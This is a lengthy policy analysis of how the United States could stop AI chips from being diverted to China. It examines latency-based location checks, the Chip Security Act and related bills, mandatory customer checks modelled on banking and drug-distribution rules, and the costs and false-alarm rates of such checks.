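CNAS also asked for more money for BIS in both years. The conditions it proposed for large exports included a contract term requiring foreign buyers to get any necessary licence before reselling. A US distributor could already add a similar term to its sales contracts.

BIS would not need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect chips inside the United States. Nor would it need the postal scheme, which CNAS proposed as a cheaper substitute for visits. Removing a chip from a server requires a technician, but CNAS argued that data centres already replace failed chips at least ten times as often as its programme would require.

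The registry and the notices would be harder to introduce for domestic sales than for exports. BIS can make reporting a condition of an export licence, but domestic sales have no such licence, so the government would need to impose the reporting duty in some other way.

### Checking location by response time

A location check can replace some visits. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 6,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server.

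The real distance is usually shorter than the distance calculated from the delay, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to prepare its answer. The owner can add delay but can't remove the delay that distance causes.

Suppose the landmark server is in Kansas City. A reply within 20 milliseconds places the chip in a circle that covers the contiguous United States, Mexico and much of Canada. Shenzhen is about 12,500 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 83 milliseconds to reply. The check therefore easily rules out China, but it can't rule out a warehouse in Tijuana. BIS could narrow the area by using landmark servers in several cities. A reply within 2 milliseconds would place the chip within 300 kilometres of the server that received it.

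Checks are harder in Southeast Asia, where most of the known diversion routes run. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a reply to a server in Singapore would have to arrive within about 17 milliseconds to rule out China, and a 20-millisecond reply would be too slow. A chip in Johor, just across the strait, could easily reply within 17 milliseconds if it had a decent connection.

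The check also has to establish that the right chip is responding. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Ohio to respond for a chip in China. Usually, the server sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it. Without the key, the computer in Ohio would have to forward the number to the chip in China and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal that the chip was far away. But if someone extracted the key from the chip, the computer in Ohio could sign the number itself and pass the check.

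A successful location check shows that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance at that moment. It does not identify the chip's owner or the people using it over the internet. If a Chinese company rented 800 H200s in Virginia, all of them could still pass. A chip can also be moved after it passes, so the checks have to continue after delivery.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because the network may be congested or the message may have taken an indirect route. The server can try many times and use the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be in Shenzhen, disconnected from the internet, or it may be an unused spare in Ohio. Location checks will catch few smugglers unless someone has to account for the chips that stop replying.

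### Security, privacy and reliability

Critics of location checks worry first about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to a bill that would require designers to make chips that can report their location from anywhere in the world. Attackers can probe any feature that responds to outside messages, and a flaw in it could affect a whole generation of chips.

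Supporters can reply that the chip only has to sign a number, so it does not need to accept commands or let anyone switch it off. This reply addresses the fear of a remote "kill switch" better than the fear of bugs, because designers would still have to write the software carefully, update it when someone finds a flaw, and protect the keys.

Data-centre operators may also not want to reveal where their chips are or how many they have, especially to a government database that a spy could steal. The timing method's lack of precision is an advantage here, because BIS could ask for proof that a chip is within 3,000 kilometres of Kansas City without learning which building it is in. Under CNAS's 2025 proposal, the owner would prove only that the chip was not in China. The privacy objection is stronger against a registry with exact addresses, which would reveal much more.

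In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports them, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that nothing was in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond.

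Foster is promoting the bill, so his account is not neutral. But the measurement is simple, and "infeasible" seems too strong. It would be fairer to call the method untested, because one that works in a laboratory may produce thousands of false alarms in data centres with strict firewalls. Some secure sites do not connect to the internet at all and would need inspections instead. A trial with a few willing cloud companies would help show how well the method works in practice.

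### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. Its data could also indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

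NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service that customers install themselves, and no US rule requires an American buyer to run it. It could help an honest company notice that someone had stolen a rack of servers, but a smuggler would not install it.

A distributor could make the software a condition of sale, at least for new customers with large orders. If the buyer later removed it, the distributor would notice that the data had stopped and could ask why. Under the know-your-customer guidance, the distributor would find it hard to ignore an unconvincing answer when the buyer placed its next order.

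### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. It was not law as of 9 December 2026, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that it was one of three export-control bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

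The defence bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Both chambers have to pass the same text before it can go to the president.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Foster as co-lead. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton as the sponsor of the Senate version. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

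Huizenga offered a further version for the defence bill on 28 June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed the wording since. Under the June text, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. It could choose among several:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
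- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them, or from another body that Commerce considers reliable
- timed location checks using a landmark server
- another method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to an embargoed country.

A large American cloud company could therefore comply without location software. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, it could also waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and made certain other findings. The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, physical changes to chips, or mechanisms that seriously weaken their cybersecurity.

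If the June deadlines stay in the bill and the president signs it in late December 2026, Commerce will have to send Congress a report in about July 2027, propose rules in September and issue final rules in December. It would then study possible improvements, which could take several more years to become compulsory.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, criticised the March version for these long deadlines and for requiring only "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman is right about the audits, as the arithmetic of sampling shows. Commerce could fix this in its rules, since a periodic audit can still be unannounced.

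The June text is also weaker than the March version because the final rule "may include", but no longer has to include, a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be. Without that duty, a smuggler could cut a chip's internet connection and the owner might not have to tell anyone that the chip had stopped responding.

The bill would do less about chips that Americans buy at home. The June text does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States. A company that exports servers to Malaysia would have to make sure they had a security mechanism, but a smuggler who buys servers in Texas and ships them as computer parts would ignore this requirement. The bill would help in such a case mainly if designers put the same software on every chip, which may be simpler than making a separate version for export, and if the software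 kept working after the chip left the country.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This record would resemble the registry CNAS proposed, but it would be optional and cover only chips abroad. To maintain it, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing a chip going to a foreign country.

Commerce's power to request information under the Chip Security Act could extend to domestic sellers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which assessed the March version of the bill, concluded that companies that need no licence but help make, sell or transfer AI chips would have to give Commerce information on request. The budget office expected them to have that information readily available. A distributor in California could name its own customer, but it might not know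 who owns the chips now.

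## Making customer checks mandatory

Today a seller has to investigate an American buyer only if it notices a red flag. Under a mandatory rule, it would have to check every buyer above a certain size, even when the order looks ordinary.

### Is the gap in the law or in its enforcement?

Jack Burnham, writing in CyberScoop, wants the United States to control chips "at the factory floor rather than the airport gate". He argues that export laws are meant to stop chips from leaving the country, so they do not stop Chinese companies from buying them inside it. As a result, he says, prosecutors often charge smugglers only with evading customs, not with illicitly obtaining the chips on American soil. He proposes a law requiring sellers to check their customers more closely before the chips reach customs.

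Burnham is right about purchases, as the example of the Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary showed. His point about prosecutions is weaker. Prosecutors charged Zheng, Kelly and English with conspiracy even though they never received a server. People who buy chips in Texas intending to export them illegally can face the same charge before the chips reach a port.

It is hard to prove what buyers intended, and a mandatory check could help. If buyers had to state where they would install the chips, and a false answer was an offence, prosecutors could charge a buyer who made up a site in Ohio. They would not have to prove that anyone planned to ship the chips to China.

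Burnham's examples, the Super Micro case and the Thai orders, were both exports. Those sellers already had to work out whether they needed a licence, and they did check their customers. The EarthMade and Tampa cases support his argument better because the buyers were American companies.

Other critics fault the government for not enforcing existing rules. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about the administration's failure to enforce the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member wants the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' customer checks, presumably the Due Diligence Rule.

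A domestic rule would need both a change in the law and money for inspectors. Better enforcement of the existing rules would mostly affect exports. Even with ten times as many agents, BIS could not punish a distributor for failing to ask who owned a buyer in Nevada that had raised no suspicion. If the law changed but the enforcement budget stayed this small, agents would struggle to read the files that the new law produced.

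### What BIS could do under existing law

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, the President controls exports, reexports and in-country transfers, none of which includes a sale within the United States.

BIS could still argue that it can regulate a domestic sale because checking the customer is a way of preventing illegal exports. The act lets BIS require compliance measures, demand information from Americans and take other steps needed to carry out the controls. Congress also wrote the substance of General Prohibition Ten into the act, so it clearly expected the law to apply to some domestic sales.

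An opponent would reply that Congress covered domestic sales only where the seller knows of a violation, and that BIS can't remove this condition by regulation. This argument could well succeed because a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

BIS's legal authority is probably weaker for stricter rules. Requiring reports of large sales would be fairly close to its existing power to demand information. A duty to verify every large buyer would be harder to defend, and BIS would almost certainly need a new statute to require licences for domestic sales.

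BIS could also get information through the Defense Production Act, which it uses to survey industries that matter for national defence. Companies have to answer these surveys. In 2024 BIS proposed using the same power to make AI developers and owners of large computing clusters report every quarter. BIS could ask every distributor to list its AI chip customers from the past three years, which would at least show how big the domestic market is.

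However, a survey would not require anyone to check a buyer or refuse an order. The maximum penalty for wilfully ignoring a survey is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and the fine is tiny compared with a $36 million order. Congress must also periodically renew the power to conduct surveys, so a permanent reporting system shouldn't depend on it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President regulate transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, once he has declared an emergency. This power could cover sales to a Chinese company's American subsidiary, but probably not sales between two American-owned companies. A seller would have to trace the buyer's ownership to know whether a rule issued under the Act applied.

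BIS could also use export licences as leverage, for instance by refusing a China licence to any company that had not verified its large American customers. Applicants already have to count their American shipments. Mayer Brown (2026) sees the January 2026 rule on chips for China as part of a trend towards requiring more substantial customer checks from exporters, and Morrison Foerster suggests that the rule's conditions may show what the government will want in future. But refusing licences would put no pressure on a distributor that never applies for one.

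Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed a voluntary version in 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), their "compliance-plus" measures include verifying addresses, banning resale by contract, auditing distributors' sales data and letting employees report smuggling anonymously. NVIDIA and other exporters would give BIS and congressional committees confidential plans. BIS would periodically check whether the companies were following them, and could also inspect records of past customer checks.

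With those inspections, the scheme would not rely only on companies' promises. But a company could decline to take part, and Grunewald and Fist say that the measures need industry support to work. A careful distributor might also lose customers to one that asked fewer questions. Congress could pass a law that applies to both distributors, sets a penalty for skipping a check and protects sellers from lawsuits by customers they turn away.

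### The bills before Congress

None of the main chip bills of 2025 and 2026 would require a seller to check a domestic buyer.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of certain chips | In the House's final defence bill, December 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Require security mechanisms for chips going abroad | In the same bill |
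| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern | Introduced |
| RESTRICT Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern, with an exception for approved Americans abroad | Introduced |
| Cloud Security Act | Make cloud companies check who is using their chips | Introduced June 2026 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward whistleblowers | Passed the Senate |

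Senator Jim Banks leads the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its purpose is to require licences for the three kinds of transaction that BIS already controls, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026). The Business Times reports that the bill aims to keep chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, such as the B200, out of China for at least 18 months.

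Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing. His approval allowed lawmakers to put the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts in the defence bill. Neither was law as of 9 December.

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would help domestic chip buyers but would not require checks on them. A company seeking a licence to export chips to a country of concern would have to certify that "United States persons have priority" in buying the chips. Without a customer check, a smuggler's American shell company might get that priority too. Congress left the measure out of the 2025 defence package after NVIDIA lobbied against it with White House support. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*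 (2026) still listed the GAIN AI and RESTRICT Acts only as introduced.

The closest bill to a customer-check law is the Cloud Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, it would require American cloud companies to find out whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in US data centres. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, says reporting would be voluntary. The two accounts are compatible if providers would have to check their users but could choose whether to report them. The bill would not require checks on companies that buy AI chips outright.

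### Lessons from banks

Banks have to identify ordinary customers as well as suspicious ones. A rule that took effect in 2018 also requires them to record who owns 25% or more of a company that opens an account. If a bank suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime, it generally has to report the transaction to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury, without telling the customer. The law protects the bank from being sued for making the report.

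FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023 from banks and other financial businesses. Investigators probably didn't follow up on most of them. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up.

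The reports are more useful than this suggests, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators say the main suspect appeared in a filing under the same law in about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution in fiscal 2022 to 2024. That figure includes routine reports of large cash payments, and it doesn't show that a filing started the case. But an investigator who already has a suspect can learn a lot from a large archive of unremarkable reports.

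Banks over-report partly because regulators can fine them for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely penalise unnecessary reports. Chip sellers would have the same incentive, but they would file far fewer reports because there are far fewer large chip buyers than bank customers.

A bank can watch an account for years and close it if something looks wrong, but a chip seller may see a single order and never hear from the buyer again. Copying the banks' reporting system without also requiring strong checks before delivery would therefore leave out most of what a chip seller can usefully do.

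### Lessons from drug distributors

Drug distribution is a closer comparison because it involves physical goods that pass through several honest companies before someone diverts them. Since 1971, American distributors of controlled drugs have had to look for suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

This worked badly for many years. The Justice Department said in 2017 that McKesson, one of the largest distributors, had filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances in Colorado over five years and reported 16 as suspicious. McKesson paid $150 million to settle that and similar allegations elsewhere. The DEA didn't make good use of the reports it got either. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that only eight of about 1,400 companies were reporting to the DEA's central database,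 while the others sent their reports to field offices.

Some distributors instead sent the DEA monthly lists of large orders they had already shipped, and in 2007 the DEA told them that this did not satisfy the rule. The lists arrived too late for the agency to stop any of those shipments. A chip rule should therefore require the seller to report a suspicious order before delivery and hold the shipment until it has resolved the suspicion.

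A pharmacy could also split its orders between distributors, each of which saw only its own sales. The DEA had sales data from all of them but for years did not let distributors see one another's totals. Under a $21 billion national settlement in 2022, the three largest distributors agreed to fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their data. BIS could set up a similar clearinghouse for chips from the start. A distributor would enter a buyer's name and see how many chips that buyer had bought elsewhere, but not from whom.

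Controlled drug customers are easier to screen than chip customers because anyone who handles the drugs commercially has to register with the DEA, so a distributor can simply refuse an unregistered customer. No register exists for chip buyers, and almost any company can have a plausible reason to want a few servers. Pharmacies also reorder constantly, which makes a strange order stand out, while a start-up may buy its only cluster once. Chips are easier to check after the sale, though, because an inspector can still look for a chip two years later, while pills are used up.

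### The cloud rule that never took effect

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed mandatory customer checks for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the business of renting out computing power. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. The Commerce Secretary could have granted exemptions or restricted access for customers from particular countries.

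Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* compares the proposal to the regulation of other industries and notes its significant civil and criminal penalties. Although the proposed rule was about foreign customers, providers would have had to ask every customer at least some questions to find out which ones were foreign.

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that Commerce had not explained what a "risk-based" identification programme had to contain, and that some covered companies had no access to the customer information they would need. Both objections would apply to chip sales. A distributor told to make "reasonable" checks would want to know whether that includes a site visit, and a server maker may have no contact with the company that will run its servers.

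In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted. Gottheimer and Moolenaar's 2026 bill suggests that nothing had replaced the proposed rule by then. Crowell & Moring (2024) trace the proposal to executive orders of January 2021 and October 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed part of the basis for the AI reporting duty.

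The rule therefore caught nobody, and there are only predictions of its burden. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider can also cut off access for a customer who turns out to have lied.

### Which buyers to check

The law could set the threshold in dollars, chips or computing power. Prices change, and counting chips would give an old A100 the same weight as a new B200, so total processing performance (TPP) is probably the best measure. A threshold of 1 million TPP a year, for example, would cover anyone who buys at least 201 A100s, 64 H100s or 28 B200s in a year.

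The 400 A100s in the Tampa case add up to 2 million TPP, twice this threshold. But a buyer who split them evenly between two sellers would stay just below it with both. Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. It could do the same for chip purchases, and a clearinghouse like the drug distributors' would help sellers notice split orders.

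### When a chip passes through three sellers

Suppose a server maker sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to the company in Ohio. If only the reseller has to check the Ohio company, the seller that knows the buyer best does the check, but that seller may be the smuggler, as prosecutors allege of EarthMade. If only the server maker has to check, the duty falls on a large company that has a compliance department but has never spoken to the buyer. If all three have to carry out the full check, the Ohio company has to answer the same questions about its data centre's power supply three times.

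A better arrangement would have the reseller do the full check and pass the end user's name and site up the supply chain before delivery. The distributor would check the reseller and contact a random sample of end users itself. The law should bar the distributor's sales staff from using the names.

In a 2017 settlement, the drug manufacturer Mallinckrodt agreed to monitor its distributors' sales using the data they sent when claiming discounts. Some chip companies may already hold similar data from resellers' requests for special prices.

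The distributor also needs to know when it may rely on the reseller's work. A bank may rely on another financial institution's identification of a customer if the reliance is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises the other institution, and the other institution certifies every year that it is doing the checks. Chip resellers don't meet the second condition because nobody supervises them. Congress could require resellers of AI chips to register with BIS and open their files to inspection.

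### What the seller should be liable for

The law could punish a seller for knowing about diversion, for missing diversion that a reasonable person would have noticed, for any diversion regardless of fault, or for skipping a required check.

| What happened | Knowledge (the present rule) | Reasonable person | Any diversion | Skipped check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller checked, the data centre lied, chips went to China | Not liable | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
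| Seller skipped the check, saw nothing odd, chips went to China | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Seller skipped the check, chips stayed in Ohio | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Seller ignored a severe power shortage at the site, chips went to China | Perhaps liable | Probably liable | Liable | Liable, if it had to compare the figures |

Making sellers liable for any diversion of their chips would give them the strongest incentive to be careful, but it would also punish sellers who did everything right. Many would then sell only to well-known companies. It is easier to enforce a rule that makes sellers liable for skipping a check, because an inspector can read the seller's records and doesn't have to trace the chips. However, a seller could comply with that rule by completing every check and still ignore what it learns.

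Congress could set a fixed penalty for skipping the check and keep the current, much larger penalties for knowingly taking part in a diversion. Sellers would then have a reason both to do the check and to act on the result.

### The 2004 safe harbour

A seller that has done its checks may still worry that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will find them inadequate if the chips later turn up in Shenzhen. BIS's proposed rule, *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), would have let a company gain protection from enforcement over a red flag by investigating and reporting it before going ahead with the sale.

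The company could not have actual knowledge of the problem, or be aware that it was more likely than not. It then had to:

1. meet the ordinary licence requirements for the item and destination
2. check the parties against the government's blacklists
3. follow BIS's guidance on finding and resolving red flags
4. send BIS a written report of the red flags and how it had resolved them, before proceeding with the transaction.

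BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree, ask for more information, tell the company it needed a licence, or take more time. The company could not treat silence as approval, but if it phoned after the date BIS had given and learned that BIS would not respond, that counted as confirmation. The company lost the protection if it had withheld important information.

The proposal covered "exports, reexports or other activities subject to the EAR", and its new definition of knowledge applied to General Prohibition Ten. A domestic seller could therefore probably have used it. The seller of the 128 servers for Ohio would have sent BIS the power calculation, the operator's letter and the plan to deliver in two stages. If BIS had agreed, the seller would have been protected even if the operator turned out to have lied.

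In exchange, BIS wanted a stricter definition of knowledge. "High probability" would have become "more likely than not", judged by what a reasonable person in the company's position would conclude. BIS said this would change little because companies already treated the two phrases alike. But a seller that thought diversion was 55% likely could argue that this was not a "high" probability, and the new wording would have ruled that argument out. A seller that honestly missed obvious signs of diversion would also have faced greater legal risk.

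The proposal sensibly varied the checks by type of seller. BIS would have expected a manufacturer filling a special order to investigate more thoroughly than a distributor selling standard equipment from stock. A freight forwarder might have had to notice a strange delivery address even if the exporter saw nothing unusual in it. A modern rule could divide the work between a server maker, a distributor and a reseller in the same way.

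BIS never adopted the proposal, for reasons that are unclear, and the EAR still refer to a "high probability". Companies had good reason to dislike it, since the stricter definition would have applied to everyone, while companies would have had to file a report and wait about six weeks for the protection. A distributor with servers in stock could lose a customer in that time. BIS also had reason to hesitate, because nervous companies might have reported every trivial red flag to get its approval.

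A safe harbour for large domestic chip sales could be quicker and narrower. A seller that completed a specified list of checks would get protection automatically and write to BIS only about red flags it could not resolve. BIS might have ten working days to object, after which the seller could deliver, but BIS could still examine its file later. This would be safer than treating silence as approval, which would suit sellers but would protect bad orders that an overworked BIS had not read about.

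Congress would also have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an employee's knowledge counted, as in the 2004 proposal, a company whose compliance staff had done every check honestly could lose its protection because a director had secretly arranged the sale with the smugglers. Ignoring the director's knowledge would let that company keep its protection, but it would also let dishonest managers hide what they knew from their compliance staff and still claim the protection.

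## What the checks cost and who could lose access to chips

If Congress made customer checks mandatory, sellers would have to pay people to screen buyers, buyers would have to wait and disclose more about their businesses, and BIS would have to review whatever the sellers sent it. No one seems to have published an estimate of these burdens for domestic AI chip sales. The closest official figures cover paperwork under the export rules, and they look too low.

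### The official estimates

Federal agencies have to estimate how long their paperwork takes. In the Due Diligence Rule for chip foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS estimated that 1,704 extra submissions would take 385 hours in total. The Federal Register notice that gave some chip designers a later deadline in 2026 has a similar estimate. PRIA's *Commerce Bureau Reviews Export Tech Explanation Form* summarises another, for a letter in which the recipient of American technology promises not to release it to nationals of certain countries.

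| Paperwork | Filings | Total hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due Diligence Rule submissions | 1,704 | 385 | 14 minutes |
| Applications to export H200-class chips to China | 100 | 28.3 | 17 minutes |
| Requests due to the later chip-designer deadline | 75 | 38 | 30 minutes |
| Letters from recipients of technology | 5,002 | 8,945 | 1.8 hours |

The first two averages are implausibly low. The Due Diligence Rule's reports include a 21-question customer form, and the company has to explain how it resolved every worrying answer. An applicant for a China licence has to show that its exports won't delay American orders and describe how the Chinese recipient screens remote users. BIS seems to have used the average for its general application form, which is 29.7 minutes. Even at that rate, 100 applications would take 49.5 hours, not 28.3.

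The letter most closely resembles the end-user certification that a domestic buyer might sign, so about two hours is a reasonable starting estimate for the certification alone. The Commerce Department puts the letter's monetary cost to the public at $0, so it has not put a dollar value on the 8,945 hours.

BIS did not analyse how the Due Diligence Rule would affect small businesses. That analysis is required only when an agency must first publish a proposed rule, and export rules are exempt from that requirement. BIS might be able to skip the analysis again if it wrote a domestic rule under the same statute. When the Commerce Department proposed customer checks for cloud companies in 2024, it did ask about small businesses, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. The question mattered to the i2Coalition, the trade group that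 submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), because most of its members are small or medium-sized.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Chip Security Act would require ten more BIS employees at $240,000 each per year, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It expected companies' costs of answering requests for information to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which a federal mandate on business counts as large. Neither estimate includes the cost of investigating domestic buyers.

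BIS might also struggle to hire. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that staff shortages in export control were adding to concerns about the competitiveness of American chip companies. If a domestic sale had to wait for BIS's answer, those shortages would make the buyer wait longer.

### What one check might cost

As an illustration, suppose a simple check takes ten hours of an employee's time at $100 an hour, and a full check takes 40 hours plus a $10,000 site inspection. The simple check would cost $1,000 and the full one $14,000.

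The full check would add 0.04% to the cost of an order for 128 servers at $281,000 each, 1.2% to an order for four, and 5% to an order for one. A large cloud company could also go through the check once and then place orders all year. Fixed compliance costs therefore favour large buyers, even if all buyers have to answer the same questions.

A delay could cost the buyer much more than the check costs the seller. If the buyer of 128 servers could rent out each of its 1,024 chips for $2 an hour, a ten-day hold would cost it about $490,000, or 35 times the cost of the full check. But the hold would cost nothing if the building wasn't ready, or if the seller did the check while the buyer was waiting for the servers anyway. Sellers should therefore start checking when they receive the order, not when the servers are ready to ship. Starting early wouldn't help a buyer who needs servers from a distributor's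 stock next week.

### Most flagged buyers would be honest

Suppose sellers receive 10,000 orders for AI chips in a year, and 50 are from buyers who plan to divert the chips. A check catches 80% of those orders and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

- True alarms: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- False alarms: 9,950 × 0.05 = about 498
- Share of flagged buyers who are diverting: 40 / 538 = about 7%

About 93% of the buyers the check flags are honest, because honest orders outnumber diversions 199 to 1. A seller that refused every flagged buyer would turn away about 12 honest companies for each smuggler it stopped, and ten smugglers would still get chips.

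Nobody knows how many domestic orders are diversions. If only five in 10,000 were, the same check would flag four of them and about 500 legitimate orders, so fewer than 1% of flagged orders would be diversions.

A size threshold would reduce false alarms. Suppose 2,000 of the orders are above the threshold, including 40 of the 50 diversions. The check would then catch 32 diversions and flag 98 honest orders, which raises the share of flagged buyers who are diverting to 25%. However, smugglers would know about the threshold, and if half of the 40 placed smaller orders instead, the check would catch only 16.

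A second check would help more. Suppose the seller investigates every flagged order again, confirms 90% of the diversions and clears 90% of the honest buyers. Without a size threshold, 36 diversions and about 50 honest orders would still be flagged.

| System | Diversions caught | Diversions missed | Honest orders still flagged | Share of flagged orders that are diversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
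| One check on every order | 40 | 10 | 498 | 7% |
| One check above the threshold | 32 | 18 | 98 | 25% |
| The same, but half of the large smugglers order less | 16 | 34 | 98 | 14% |
| Two checks on every order | 36 | 14 | 50 | 42% |
| Two checks above the threshold | 29 | 21 | 10 | 75% |

The second check works this well only if it uses different evidence from the first. If the first check covers the buyer's history, the second could be a call to the data centre. Asking the buyer for more documents would be much less useful, because a forger can supply them and an honest start-up may not have any.

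The threshold also saves sellers money. At the illustrative prices above, simple checks on all 10,000 orders and full checks on the 538 flagged ones would cost them about $17.5 million. With the threshold, checks would cost about $3.8 million.

### Who the false alarms would affect

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average, and some buyers would face a much higher one. Suppose 1,000 of the honest orders come from new companies and the check flags 30% of those orders. New companies would then account for 300 of the 498 false alarms, though they placed a tenth of the honest orders. The rate for everyone else would be about 2%.

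Start-ups do badly on these checks because many of the warning signs are also signs of being new. Those on the foundry form include having no website, using an email address without the company's domain name, and placing an order that seems too large for the company. An order from a five-person start-up that has just raised $50 million could easily seem too large. A letter from an investor could resolve the concern, but only if the seller gave the start-up a chance to provide one.

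A list of trusted buyers would spare well-known companies these questions, but it would probably leave out start-ups. The Due Diligence Rule began with 33 approved chip designers, nearly all of them large companies such as Apple, Boeing and Microsoft. Others could apply, but officials reviewing applications may consider a company's compliance record, and new companies have little record to show.

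A threshold set in computing power would cover more small buyers as chips improved. At 1 million TPP a year, the example used in the discussion of mandatory checks, a start-up could buy four eight-chip H100 servers without a check, but four eight-chip B200 servers would total about 1.15 million TPP and require one. Unless Congress raised the threshold regularly, it would eventually cover almost every buyer.

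Other buyers would have different problems:

- **Universities.** They are easy to identify, but the purchasing office that signs the form may not know what the laboratory will run or which outside collaborators will use the servers. A delay could also be expensive if the laboratory has to spend a grant by a fixed date.
- **Small cloud providers.** Their customers change constantly, and each one may have a parent company somewhere else. Fenwick explains that the 2024 cloud proposal would have made providers investigate foreign owners with at least 25% of a customer, as well as people with substantial control over it. A large provider can spread the cost of such a system over far more customers.
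- **Resellers.** Naming their customers to a supplier could cost them those customers, and a cautious supplier might refuse an order for stock because it has no end user yet.
- **Second-hand buyers.** The seller might be a failing start-up that has never checked a customer. If a previous owner had lost the paperwork, buyers might avoid perfectly legal servers. Lower resale prices would then make new servers more expensive to own.

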